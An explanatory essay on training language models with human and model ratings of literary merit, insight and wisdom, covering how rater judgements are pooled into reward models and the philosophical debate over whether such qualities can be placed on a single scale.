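# Training AI on Numerical Ratings of Literary Quality, Scholarly Insight and Wisdom

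## How a reader's judgement becomes a training signal

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Its developers first train it on an enormous body of existing text, then on examples of good answers, which it learns to imitate. After that it writes fluently, but neither stage ranks one fluent answer above another. To get a ranking, developers ask people to judge texts, convert the judgements into numbers, and train the model to write text that receives high numbers. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It became prominent with InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI presented in 2022.

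A developer can collect scores for the literary merit of a story, the insight of an essay on *Hamlet* or the wisdom of a piece of advice in the same way as scores for the clarity of a summary, because the method doesn't depend on which quality the numbers stand for. Whether a score can represent such a judgement depends on how the reader turns the judgement into a number and how the developer uses that number to train the model.

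### From the reader to the model

A rater is a person who scores or compares texts. The rater usually sees a request and two answers to it. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) give two reasons why developers ask for a comparison instead of simply commissioning a perfect answer. Tone and creativity have no single correct example to copy, and people often find it much easier to compare two drafts than to write an ideal one.

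The record of a reader's judgement is brief. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a public dataset from the chip maker NVIDIA, more than 6,400 raters compared pairs of answers. They chose among six grades of preference, from "much better" for one answer to "much better" for the other, and gave a reason of 10 to 50 words. They could instead reject both answers as invalid. For NVIDIA's earlier *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), raters scored each answer on a five-step rating scale (a fixed set of ordered numbers) for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

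Training needs one value for each text, so developers have to combine the judgements of several raters, most simply by averaging them. Both NVIDIA teams first discarded the judgements furthest from the rest, which matters a great deal for a text that divides its readers.

A small group of expert readers could not read everything a model writes during training. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, used up to about 100,000 scored samples to train a small model to write short stories of about a thousand words each. Developers therefore train a reward model, a second model that learns from human judgements to give any text a single number. In the common design that Liu and colleagues describe, developers take an existing language model and replace its last layer, which would choose the next word, with one that outputs a number.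 They then adjust the whole model, using a simple statistical model of how people choose, until the texts that raters preferred tend to score higher than the texts they rejected.

After that, training can run without a rater. The language model writes answers to many requests, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm shifts the language model slightly towards the kind of answer that scored well. A penalty keeps the language model near its starting point, because an imperfect reward model gives some bad texts high scores, and a language model that drifts far enough may produce them. Developers usually repeat this process, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that they keep updating the preference data and the reward model.

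In *Rewarding Creativity*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese company Alibaba had professional screenwriters compare more than 4,000 pairs of stories. The team used these judgements, and others from language models, to train a generative reward model, which writes out its reasoning before giving its verdict. On 500 test pairs, it picked the screenwriters' choice 68% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The team then used the reward model to train a model that writes stories.

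### Where model judges replace people

A model judge is a general language model that developers ask to score or compare texts in place of a rater. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) describes the simplest version, in which the model reads two answers and picks the better one. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), model judges can compare the pairs from which a reward model learns, or supply the reward directly while the language model trains.

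Li and colleagues at Alibaba extended the screenwriters' work by having several models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, judge more pairs of stories. They kept only the pairs for which every judge chose the same story in both orders. Ye and Benton used Claude Opus 4.1 instead of a human expert. It wrote a critique of each story and then gave it a score out of 100. When it scored the same story repeatedly with the same instructions, the scores had a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points.

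The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), from another Chinese developer, describes a trained reward model for questions without a definite answer, such as creative writing. By *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company had stopped using reward models that output only a number. The model being trained now also acts as the judge, guided by rubrics (written lists of criteria), and DeepSeek reports that this needs only a minimal set of human judgements.

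People still supply some of the judgements. Anthropic wrote in January 2026 that Claude ranks possible responses and that these rankings can help train later versions of Claude. But the system card it released with Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 still mentions paid workers who help improve its models through "preference selection". In 2025 Wang and colleagues took the continued hiring of human specialists by OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as a sign that expert judgements remain valuable. That seems fair, although the specialists in their project were scientists, programmers and speakers of particular languages, not novelists or critics.

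Some human judgements come from people who did not know they were rating anything for a machine. *LitBench* (2025) took 43,000 pairs of stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) used a model trained on preferences from Reddit votes as its standard for judging stories, but warned that agreement with this standard would not establish quality as humans judge it.

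### Goods that resist measurement

Developers can do without a reward model for tasks whose answers can be checked directly, such as arithmetic and programming. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes fixed rules that check the final answer to a mathematics problem and a compiler that runs code against test cases. DeepSeek prefers such checks where they exist because they are hard to cheat.

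Literary merit, scholarly insight and wisdom have no agreed unit like the kilogram. *UniCreative* (2026), which argues for comparisons over scores, points out that an "8/10" for a story is ambiguous without a fixed reference. One rater may mean "good for an amateur" and another "nearly as good as Chekhov". Asking raters which of two stories is better avoids this ambiguity but doesn't provide a unit.

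Story prompts also have no answer key. *LitBench* observes that authors may write different but equally valid stories from the same prompt, so a checker has nothing to compare a new story against.

The value of such a text also depends on where it appears and who reads it. "Forgive your brother" may be wise advice for one person and dangerous for another whose brother is violent. A remark about *Middlemarch* can strike a student as a discovery and a specialist as common knowledge without either of them being wrong.

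Finally, two good critics can read a novel closely, hear each other out and still disagree, unlike two people who differ over a sum, who can find the mistake by checking the working. *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024) provides some evidence that instructions alone do not remove disagreement. Two raters scored each answer from 1 to 5 after a training session, using a rubric and a sample answer worth a 5. Their scores matched 52.2% of the time, differed by one point 30.7% of the time and differed by more than that 17.1% of the time. They commonly agreed on which answers were poor and often differed over which were very good. They were rating model responses rather than literature, and nobody asked them to discuss their differences, so the study cannot show that the disagreement would have lasted. But if raters with a sample answer in front of them differ most at the top of the scale, it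 would be surprising if readers of fiction agreed more.

Judgements of a quality that is hard to measure need not be arbitrary, since most readers can tell a hopeless story from a competent one. Many tasks also involve both features that can be checked automatically, such as a story's length, and features that need a reader's judgement. For HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues asked raters whether code had enough comments to be readable, which no test case can determine.

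### Two stories and five readers

Suppose five readers score two stories from 1 to 5. The first story is careful, clear, well made and a little familiar, and all five readers give it a 3. The second is strange, and three readers think it superb while two think it a failure. The developer must decide from these ten scores which story is better.

| | Careful story | Strange story |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 5, 5, 5, 1, 1 |
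| Mean | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| Middle score | 3 | 5 |
| Lowest score | 3 | 1 |
| Readers who scored it higher | 2 | 3 |

The strange story has the higher mean, 3.4, although no reader thought it was slightly above average. A third story with scores of 3, 3, 3, 4 and 4 would have the same mean, so a developer who keeps only the mean can't tell a story that everyone mildly likes from one that readers love or hate. If the developer cares most about not putting anyone off, and so ranks the stories by their lowest score instead, the careful story wins on the same set of scores.

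For the helpfulness scores in HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues had three raters score each answer first. If their scores differed by more than two points, two more raters joined, and the team kept only the three scores closest together. Under this rule, the strange story, with scores of 5, 5, 5, 1 and 1, would enter the data as 5, 5 and 5 whichever readers went first, with no sign that they had disagreed. If one admirer changed their score to 1, the mean of all five would fall from 3.4 to 2.6, but the three kept scores would go from all 5s to all 1s.

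In a pilot for *IntelliAsk* (2026), a project that trains models to ask good questions about research papers, raters scored questions from 1 to 5 for effort, evidence and grounding. Over 85% of the scores were a 1 or a 5. This suggests that raters can leave the middle of a scale nearly unused, in which case an average of 3.4 describes very few of the judgements behind it. It does not prove that raters split over the same question, since a mixture of plainly good and plainly bad questions would produce the same figure.

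### Where information can be lost

Pooling is only one of the places where part of a judgement can disappear. In the order of the chain, they are these:

1. The choice of raters. Five other readers might have split differently over the strange story, or not at all. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their reward model reflects the preferences of the particular people who took part and may miss other aesthetic perspectives and cultural contexts.

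2. The step from reading to record, where the reasons go. One reader may have given the strange story a 1 for being obscure and another for being obvious. The Alibaba screenwriters' training data held only their verdicts, so Li and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro compose reasons, and kept about 1,400 cases in which it reached the screenwriters' verdict with the stories in either order. Those reasons may be good ones, but they are not the screenwriters' own.

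3. The form of the answer. A plain comparison may hide how strong a preference is, while raters use the numbers on a scale differently, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes. Even graded comparisons have this trouble. In HelpSteer3, judgements from one contractor's raters clustered around a clear "better" for one answer or the other, and those from another contractor's raters around near-equality. Wang and colleagues suspect that the contractors trained their raters differently, though easier requests could also explain it. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, add that when raters must pick a winner, one of two bad texts gets a vote.

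4. Pooling and cleaning. Filtering by the contractor and the research team removed about half of all individual judgements from HelpSteer2. For HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues dropped samples on which even the three closest raters were far apart, partly because such a task might be "overly subjective". For questions of fact this is sensible housekeeping. In a collection of stories it would take out many of the cases that critics would most want to argue about.

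5. The reward model. It outputs a single number per text, so it cannot report that three readers in five would love a story and two would hate it. It also gets many judgements wrong. The same Alibaba verdicts that the generative reward model matched 68% of the time defeated a conventional one almost completely, at 54%.

6. The model judge, where one stands in for a person, because its own leanings then replace the reader's. Chakrabarty and colleagues show a language model comparing a paragraph by Annie Ernaux, who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in 2022, with one it had written itself. It chose its own, citing emotional depth and smoother flow. One example proves little about how common this is, but a developer who saw only the verdict would have had no reason to doubt it.

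7. The final training, in which the language model gets the number and nothing else. If the strange story has 3.4 and the careful one 3.0, training pushes towards strangeness; with one reader's change of mind it pushes the other way. In neither case does the language model receive any sign that the readers disagreed.

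## What a single scale of quality assumes

In the example of the five readers, the strange story ranked above the careful one because its mean score was 3.4 and the careful one's was 3.0. Scores can represent "better than" only if literary works meet two conditions that numbers always meet, which decision theorists call completeness and transitivity. Completeness means that, of any two novels, either one is better or they are equally good. Transitivity means that if *Emma* is better than *Persuasion*, and *Persuasion* is better than *Mansfield Park*, then *Emma* is better than *Mansfield Park*.

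For a finite set of novels, these conditions are also enough. A critic could sort the novels from worst to best and number them in order. Those numbers would be ordinal, showing which book is better but not by how much. An average needs a cardinal scale, which the philosopher Ruth Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, illustrates with a thermometer, where every degree is the same size. A mean rating of 3.4 makes sense only if the step from 1 to 2 represents the same difference in literary merit as the step from 4 to 5, which is a strong assumption.

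### When comparisons run in a circle

Even a sensible way of judging can violate transitivity. Suppose a reader ranks three novels, A, B and C, on prose, plot and character, and prefers whichever of any two novels ranks higher on at least two of these. The reader can then prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

| | Prose | Plot | Character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | A | B | C |
| Middle | B | C | A |
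| Worst | C | A | B |

Suppose a reader compares texts on prose, plot and character, and prefers whichever is better on at least two of the three. A beats B on prose and character, B beats C on prose and plot, and C beats A on plot and character. Giving each text a single score cannot reproduce these preferences. The same cycle arises if the three rankings come from three readers who vote on each pair, even though each reader's ranking is consistent. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in the eighteenth century.

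When votes on merit form a cycle, people usually blame the method of comparison rather than conclude that merit itself is cyclic. The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz, in *Incommensurability and Vagueness* (2009), treats the transitivity of "better than" as a conceptual truth. A developer who fits scores to cyclic votes has to overrule at least one of them. That may be acceptable, but completeness is harder to defend than transitivity.

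### One mended page

Suppose a critic who has studied *Moby-Dick* and *Middlemarch* for years judges that neither is the better novel. An editor then improves one weak page of *Moby-Dick*. The revised *Moby-Dick* is better than the original, but the critic still doesn't consider it better than *Middlemarch*, because the two novels were never so closely matched that one page could decide between them.

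If the two novels had been equally good, that answer would be a mistake. If both score 90, the mended *Moby-Dick* must score more, say 90.1, which also puts it above *Middlemarch*. Giving the originals different scores would contradict the critic's first judgement, that neither was better, so no set of scores fits all three judgements.

Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* traces versions of it to the 1950s and includes one by Derek Parfit about a literary prize. A poet and a novelist are competing for the prize, and neither is the better candidate. A second poet is slightly better than the first, but Parfit held that the second poet need not be better than the novelist.

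Rabinowicz calls two things incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equally good, and points out that even ordinal numbers cannot represent how such things compare. Chang uses the word in a weaker sense, for values that lack a common unit but may still be ranked. Literary merit is almost certainly incommensurable in Chang's sense. The example of the mended page matters because it also casts doubt on whether literary merit can be ranked.

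A five-step rating scale hides the difficulty. Both novels get a 5, and so does the mended *Moby-Dick*, so the ratings don't reflect the editor's changes. Two 5s may mean that the novels are equal, that the scale is too coarse to separate them, or that the rater would rather not rank them. A reward model usually has no option to leave a pair unranked. Its scores run to many decimal places, so it will rank almost every pair, including those the critic would decline to rank.

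Some things seem impossible to compare only because the question is unclear. Chang stresses that one thing is never simply better than another, only better in some respect, such as beauty or market value. A rater asked which story is "better" has to choose the respect, and two raters may choose different ones. Clearer instructions can fix that, but they can't help with the two novels, where the critic already knows that the respect is literary merit.

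### Ignorance, vagueness and parity

One of the novels may be better even though the critic can't tell. If so, a true scale exists, raters measure it with some error, and more raters should help. But it is hard to say what the critic doesn't know when both books are at hand. In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, the philosopher Kangyu Wang (2025) makes a similar point about Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between fighting for the Free French and looking after his mother. Wang argues that knowing exactly how each choice would turn out would not have made the decision easier. A defender of the hidden ranking can reply that the critic doesn't know the correct way to weigh Melville's range against George Eliot's understanding of people. That reply is consistent, but it gives a developer no way to find out whether the average of a thousand raters is approaching the truth or only their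 shared taste.

John Broome and others think the critic's difficulty comes from vagueness. "Bald" has borderline cases that counting the hairs more carefully doesn't settle, and "better" may be similar. There are several reasonable ways to make it precise, some giving more weight to range and others to character. If *Moby-Dick* wins on some and *Middlemarch* on others, it is neither true nor false that *Moby-Dick* is better. Mending one page is too small an improvement to make them all agree. *The small improvement argument* (2008) concludes that the argument cannot distinguish this kind of vagueness from real incomparability. On the vagueness view, there are several scales of merit, each complete, and a developer who trains on one has chosen it over others that are just as reasonable.

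Broome goes further and argues that vagueness leaves no room for incommensurability. Applied to the novels, the argument runs like this:

1. Let the editor keep mending *Moby-Dick* until it is plainly better than *Middlemarch*. If the novels were incommensurable at the start, they stop being so somewhere along the way.
2. Surely no single page marks the spot. So there is a borderline version, of which it is neither true nor false that it is better than *Middlemarch*. It is plainly false, however, that *Middlemarch* is better than this version.
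3. Broome's "collapsing principle" holds that if it is false that y is better than x, and not false that x is better than y, then x is better than y.
4. The borderline version is therefore better than *Middlemarch*, and so it was not borderline.

Broome accepts the borderline cases and denies incommensurability. His argument depends on step 3, which Rabinowicz rejects. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, several philosophers have found counterexamples to that step. Vagueness may well explain the critic's hesitation, but Broome has not shown that it is the only explanation.

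Chang answers that "better", "worse" and "equally good" leave out a fourth way in which two works can compare, called parity. Mozart and Michelangelo, for example, are on a par in creativity because they can be compared, but neither was more creative and their gifts were too different to be equal. To show that they are comparable, Chang imagines a line of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the last, from Michelangelo down to one plainly less creative than Mozart. The last sculptor is comparable with Mozart, and Chang argues that a small change of a single kind cannot make a comparable pair incomparable, so Michelangelo must be comparable with Mozart too. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this argument exploits the vagueness of "comparable". The old puzzle of the heap similarly depends on the vagueness of "heap", since taking away one grain never seems to destroy a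 heap, but taking away enough of them does.

Joseph Raz accepted that some options are incomparable, and thought that reason then permits us to choose either. Raz also held that refusing to compare can be part of valuing something. On this view, someone who would weigh a month with their spouse against a sum of money has a different idea of companionship from someone who is offended by the offer. Elizabeth Anderson starts from the attitudes that different goods deserve. We may owe loyalty to a friend and care to a parent, but that need not tell us which of the two is worth more. Anderson thinks there is no truth about a comparison that would serve no purpose, and calls the project of ranking all works of art by intrinsic aesthetic value "foolish, boring, and stultifying". Chang replies that people sometimes do need such comparisons, and someone deciding how to spend a museum's budget would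 probably agree.

The dispute is unsettled, but it affects how to treat disagreement between raters. Suppose two critics rank the novels in opposite orders. If there is a hidden true ranking, at least one of them is wrong. On the other views, both may be reasonable, and Rabinowicz defines parity as a case in which reason permits either preference. A research team that discards outlying judgements as errors is assuming, perhaps without noticing, that a hidden true ranking exists.

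### Hume, Kant and Sibley on taste

A scale built from many people's ratings needs some reason to think that their verdicts can be judged by a common standard. David Hume offered one in "Of the Standard of Taste" (1757). He held that beauty is a feeling in the reader, not a property of the poem, but that some readers are better placed to have the right feeling. A true judge has good sense, notices small differences, has practised on many works and compared them, and is free of prejudice. Hume took the joint verdict of such judges as the standard.

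Hume illustrates delicacy with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen taste a wine, and one detects a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. The company laughs at both until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather thong. The story shows how two different verdicts can both be accurate, but literature has no equivalent of the key to confirm them. Hume relied on time instead, trusting that great works outlast fashion, but later readers can also reject a critic's judgment. He thought the essayist Joseph Addison obviously had far more genius than John Bunyan, and few readers would now agree.

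Hume wrote the classic defence of a common standard, but he accepted that true judges could disagree. A reader might prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and Hume saw no fault in this and no way to decide which preference was right. So even in his view, some preferences should not be ranked on any scale.

In *Artificial Aesthetics*, the economist Karim (2026) takes a more optimistic view of Hume, describing reinforcement learning from human feedback as "industrializing Hume's standard" because developers train models on the combined preferences of thousands of raters, who are presumably experts. The comparison depends on that presumption, since pooling the verdicts of people who lack the qualifications Hume required of critics gives their average taste rather than his standard.

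Karim also had 117 people rate texts by four language models for clarity, tone, prose quality, conciseness and originality. A single factor accounted for 63.2% of the variation in the ratings. This gives some support to using one scale, since criteria that rise and fall together seldom conflict. But the texts were an economics explanation, an email to a manager and some travel advice, and Karim suspects a halo effect, in which a good general impression raises every rating. The qualities people favoured also depended on the purpose of their choice. People who had to pick the most beautiful model favoured shorter, more direct texts, while those choosing one for their own use gave more weight to originality and prose quality.

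Immanuel Kant's *Critique of Judgement* (1790) explains why counting verdicts may not settle whether a work is good. Kant holds that someone who calls a poem beautiful is claiming that everyone ought to agree, not just saying that they like it. Yet no proof can compel that agreement, because no rule leads from a description of the poem to its beauty. Kant imagines a young poet whom neither the public nor his friends can persuade that his poem is bad. He changes his mind of his own accord later, when practice has sharpened his judgement. If Kant is right, a rater who marks a story up because other people admire it is reporting those people's taste. The rating also doesn't show whether the rater thinks everyone should admire the story or just enjoyed it, since a rater could give it a 4 in either case.

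Frank Sibley sharpened the point about rules in "Aesthetic Concepts" (1959), arguing that features can rule out an aesthetic verdict but never guarantee one. A picture all in pale pastels cannot be garish. One vase is delicate because of its pale colours and thin curves, but another with the same features may be insipid. Features seem equally unable to guarantee a taut sentence or a moving ending, which is a serious difficulty for rubrics made up of features that anyone can check.

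Sibley's argument leaves open whether a machine can predict aesthetic verdicts, since a reward model learns from examples and needs no list of conditions. Sibley himself described a person much like a reward model, who has no taste but observes shrewdly, collects generalisations and often says the right thing. He thought such a person could never be confident, because a slight change in the object might upset the calculation without warning. By the same reasoning, a reward model should fail where a slight change to a text alters its quality, and developers can test this.

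### The case for ranking anyway

Yet people compare literary merit routinely. Editors accept one manuscript and reject dozens, examiners grade essays, and juries choose one novel from more than a hundred. If such comparisons were impossible, these people would be guessing or pretending, and often they plainly aren't. Readers can rank *Middlemarch* above a hurried imitation without a theory of value.

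Some philosophers think that the critic who refuses to rank *Moby-Dick* and *Middlemarch* must be confused. In *The Case for Comparability*, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2020) argue that every comparative expression in ordinary language obeys completeness. For any two things, one is at least as good as the other, just as one is at least as tall as the other. They argue that we need this principle to explain why certain everyday inferences seem obviously valid, and that giving it up has absurd consequences. The inference "this one isn't as good as that one, so that one is better" does seem valid. Still, the critic doesn't seem to have misunderstood the word "better".

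A single scale also prevents a series of acceptable revisions from making a draft worse. Suppose a writing system accepts any revision that is not worse than the current draft. It replaces draft A with a very different draft B, because neither is better than the other. Then it replaces B with A-minus, a slightly damaged copy of A, for the same reason. The draft is now worse than it was at the start, and the system can repeat the process. A single score would prevent this, since A-minus would score below A. A rule against accepting anything worse than an earlier draft would also prevent it, but the system would have to store every draft it had replaced.

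Even so, editors, examiners and prize juries have to make far fewer comparisons than a reward model does. An editor decides whether a manuscript is good enough for one list in one season. An examiner sorts essays into a few broad bands. A jury compares a shortlist once, and can defend its choice if no other book was better, even if several were on a par with the winner. In 2019 the Booker Prize judges could not choose between Margaret Atwood and Bernardine Evaristo, so they broke the rules and gave the prize to both. A reward model has to place any text above or below almost any other, and training then adjusts the AI according to the difference.

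The best defence of scores may come from Aristotle. According to Chang, he denied that money could measure everything of value but suggested that an agreed currency might serve well enough for practical purposes. Sociologists call creating such a common measure commensuration. A score for literary merit could be useful in the same way, even if it did not compare every pair of novels accurately, provided people remember that they invented the unit.

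### How alignment researchers use these arguments

AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act on human values, mostly assumes that a single quantity can represent those values. For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers and found that 90% treated values as measurable, 87% used some form of utility maximisation, and 82% used preferences as a proxy for values. These figures are less surprising than they look because the team drew its sample from work citing four well-known papers, most of them about training on human preferences. As the team acknowledges, maximising a quantity is built into that method.

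Critics of the assumption have drawn heavily on philosophers. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) gives incommensurable values as one reason to doubt that reward functions can represent what people care about. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) lists completeness among the axioms behind using a single reward, and repeats an earlier objection that this axiom rules out incomparable virtues such as justice and mercy. Chang argued in a Cherwell interview, *Ruth Chang* (2026), that the three ordinary relations of more, less and equal suit lengths and weights but not values.

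*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) extends the objection from theory to preference datasets, which generally make raters choose between two answers and don't let them record that the answers are incomparable. HelpSteer3's raters could reject both answers as invalid, but valid answers can also be incomparable. Adding an "incomparable" option may not be enough. Wang doubts that most people could reliably tell "incomparable" from "equal" or "not sure", and the philosophers' own disagreements make that doubt reasonable.

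### Whether several objectives only postpone the weighing

One remedy is to keep separate scores, for example for originality and craft. A developer can then discard any story that scores lower than another on one and no higher on the other. Economists call the remaining stories the Pareto frontier. Spizzirri (2026) argues in *The Specification Trap* that this only defers the problem, because the system must eventually act, and must then apply a hidden weighting, pick arbitrarily or ask a person.

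If the developer combines the scores as a weighted sum, the objection is correct but understates the problem. Suppose three stories score as follows for originality and craft: A gets 10 and 0, B gets 0 and 10, and C gets 4 and 4. All three are on the frontier. Whatever the weights, as long as they add up to 1, C totals 4 and either A or B totals at least 5. So C can never come first, although it is the only story with any merit on both counts. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) states the general result, that weighted sums cannot reach options in the parts of the frontier that curve inwards. Other formulas can, such as ranking the stories by their lower score, which puts C first, but that is also a choice about how to weigh originality against craft.

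Sometimes two values don't have to be weighed against each other. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, describe an arborist and a baker who quarrel over a rare orange until they discover that one wants the seeds and the other the rind. They prove that, when two values favor different options, looking more closely at the options has some chance of revealing one that is best on both, provided the chooser hasn't already ruled out that possibility. This helps more with writing than with judging. A model choosing between a clear draft and a strange one can try a third that is clearer than the first and stranger than the second, but a jury comparing two finished novels can't add a third.

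Spizzirri's argument also assumes that the system must settle on a single policy, or way of acting. A language model's policy is a set of probabilities over many possible texts, so a single policy can include both stories like *Moby-Dick* and stories like *Middlemarch*. Something still has to determine how often each kind appears, but nobody has to declare one kind better, and a reader who gets one of each can choose between them. Spizzirri objects that asking people doesn't scale. This is true of the millions of judgements made in training, but much less true of one reader with two drafts.

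Wang points out that a frontier also fails to separate hard choices from easy ones. If the objectives are originality, craft and the quality of the title, a masterpiece with a clumsy title and a hopeless novel with a perfect one are both on the frontier, even though any reader would easily choose the masterpiece.

Wang proposes using several reward models with slightly different weights and counting one option as better only when all of them rank it higher. Suppose story A scores 8 for originality and 5 for craft, and story B scores 5 and 8. A model that gives originality 60% of the weight ranks A higher, by 6.8 to 6.2, and one that gives it 40% ranks B higher by the same margin. If revising a page of A raises its craft score to 5.5, both models rank the new version above the old one, but the second still ranks B above it, by 6.8 to 6.5. The pair of models therefore matches the critic's answer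 that the revision improves A without making it better than B, which a single score could not do.

The same behaviour would fit Broome's account, with each reward model as one way of making "better" precise, so it doesn't settle how the two stories are related. Wang has proposed the design but not built it. Someone would also have to decide which weights are reasonable enough to include. With weights of 55% and 45% instead, the two models would still disagree about the original stories. After the page was mended, one model would rank A ahead, and the other would score it just behind B, at 6.63 to 6.65. With a slightly narrower range of weights, mending that page would put A ahead on both models.

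## How raters score creative work and how far they agree

Human raters decide for themselves how much to weigh originality against craft and how good a story must be to get a 4. They may also decide quickly. Raters in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) earned $3 for a 20-minute task and could move on from a story after 45 seconds. Gardiner (2004), in *The Impact of Essay Features on Initial Impressions*, describes a common complaint that markers of essay examinations read hastily and let a first impression determine the mark.

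### Turning an impression into a number

Averaging ratings from 1 to 5 treats an ordinal scale as an interval scale, one with equal steps, and this can decide which story ranks higher. The careful story, with five 3s, has a mean of 3, while the strange one, with three 5s and two 1s, has a mean of 3.4. If readers use 1 for failure and 3 to 5 for degrees of success, the distance from 1 to 3 might really be three times the distance from 3 to 5. Changing each 3 to a 4 would reflect those distances and keep the ratings in the same order, but the careful story would then rank higher, with a mean of 4 against 3.4.

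Researchers can estimate the size of the steps instead of assuming it. *Rating the Raters* (2026) and *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) both use the many-facet Rasch model, which comes from educational testing. For two neighbouring scores, such as 3 and 4, the model takes the odds that a rater gives the higher one and sets

log odds = quality of the text − severity of the rater − difficulty of the criterion − threshold between the two scores

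Each pair of neighbouring scores has its own threshold, so moving from 4 to 5 may take more quality than moving from 2 to 3. Suppose a rater with a severity of 0 is equally likely to give a text a 3 or a 4. A rater with a severity of 1, choosing between the same two scores, would give it a 4 only about 27% of the time.

Severity is a rater's habit of scoring low. It does little harm if every rater scores every text, but if a strict rater gets one story and a lenient rater gets another, the second story may score higher only because of who rated it. Correlations don't reveal differences in severity, because a rater who gives three stories 2, 3 and 4 correlates perfectly with one who gives them 3, 4 and 5. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 model judges mark 977 Brazilian school essays on a 1,000-point scale. Their correlations with the human marks were all between .47 and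 .56, yet their average marks differed by as much as 219 points. On a set of English essays, two trained human raters differed in severity by only about 1% of the scale, so training seems able to remove most differences in severity, at least where raters share an official marking guide.

The halo effect that Karim suspected can distort ratings of stories too, as when a reader moved by the ending gives the dialogue an extra point. It is hard to prove, because a good writer often does both well, and the two scores would then rise together anyway. Sunkavalli roughly halved the effect in model judges by asking about each criterion in a separate request. Human raters can't forget the ending between questions, but they could score the dialogue in every story before scoring any endings.

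Raters also give mostly middling scores, which educational researchers call central tendency. Raters who use more of the scale therefore have more influence on the average. If one rater gives two stories 3 and 4, and another gives them 5 and 1, the first story averages 4 and the second 2.5, although each rater preferred a different story. In *The Reader is the Metric*, Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) address this by rescaling each reader's scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. However, if a reader happened to see only bad stories, the best of them still gets a 1.

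The Rasch model corrects for raters' severity and for uneven steps in the rating scale, but it assigns each text a single quality value for all raters. If one rater likes strange stories more than the others do, the model treats that preference as error.

### Measuring agreement

Counting how often two raters give the same score overstates their agreement, because some matches happen by chance. If two editors each reject 90% of submissions at random, they will still agree on 82% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

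kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the editors agree on 88% of submissions, kappa is 0.06 divided by 0.18, or about .33. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Krippendorff's alpha works on the same principle. *When to Call an Apple Red* (2026) explains that alpha suits any type of scale and can be calculated when some scores are missing. It can also treat a 4 and a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 and a 5.

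The intraclass correlation, or ICC, asks how much of the variation in scores comes from the texts:

ICC = variation between texts / (variation between texts + variation from raters and error)

This version of the ICC, for a single rater, falls when raters differ in severity as well as when they rank texts differently. It also depends on how much the texts vary. If the texts contribute 3 units of variation and everything else contributes 2, the ICC is .60. If the same raters score a shortlist whose texts contribute only half a unit, it drops to .20, although the raters are no worse at their job. Two drafts that one model writes from the same prompt probably resemble a shortlist more than a pile of unsolicited manuscripts, so agreement figures from a very mixed collection may overstate how well raters agree on such drafts.

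### What happened when people marked essays and stories

The best-known study of disagreement over writing is *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* (Diederich, French and Carlton, 1961), from the Educational Testing Service, an American examination body. Fifty-three English teachers, social scientists, natural scientists, writers and editors, lawyers, and business executives graded 300 papers by first-year college students on a nine-step scale. Every paper received at least five different grades, and 94% received at least seven. This spread partly reflects the number of readers, since each additional reader is another chance for an unusual grade. The median correlation between two readers is more informative, and it was still low, at .31.

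Diederich and colleagues wanted to see how people grade when nobody controls them, so their figure doesn't show how closely trained markers can agree. The mixture of professions doesn't seem to explain the low agreement, since readers in each field agreed slightly better with the English teachers than with one another. The analysis also found a substantial core of agreement about general merit. *A Factor Analysis of English Essay Readers* (Torgerson and Green, 1950), an earlier and much smaller study of 20 readers and 38 essays, also found a large common factor.

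In the consensual assessment technique, which the psychologist Teresa Amabile introduced in 1982, people with experience in a field independently rate a set of poems, stories or collages. They compare the works with one another rather than with an ideal, without training or a definition of creativity. If their ratings still agree, researchers use the combined ratings as the measure of creativity.

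The technique can produce high agreement. In one test, 13 experts judged 103 stories, 103 personal narratives and 102 poems by American eighth-graders. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, 2026), which collects published figures on human agreement, gives correlations of .66 to .79 between pairs of these judges. So people can agree about creativity without a rubric, at least when the writers are 13 or 14 and vary widely in skill. *A scattered CAT* (Cseh and Jeffries) notes that researchers consider the technique a "gold standard", but that its reliability depends on how they carry it out.

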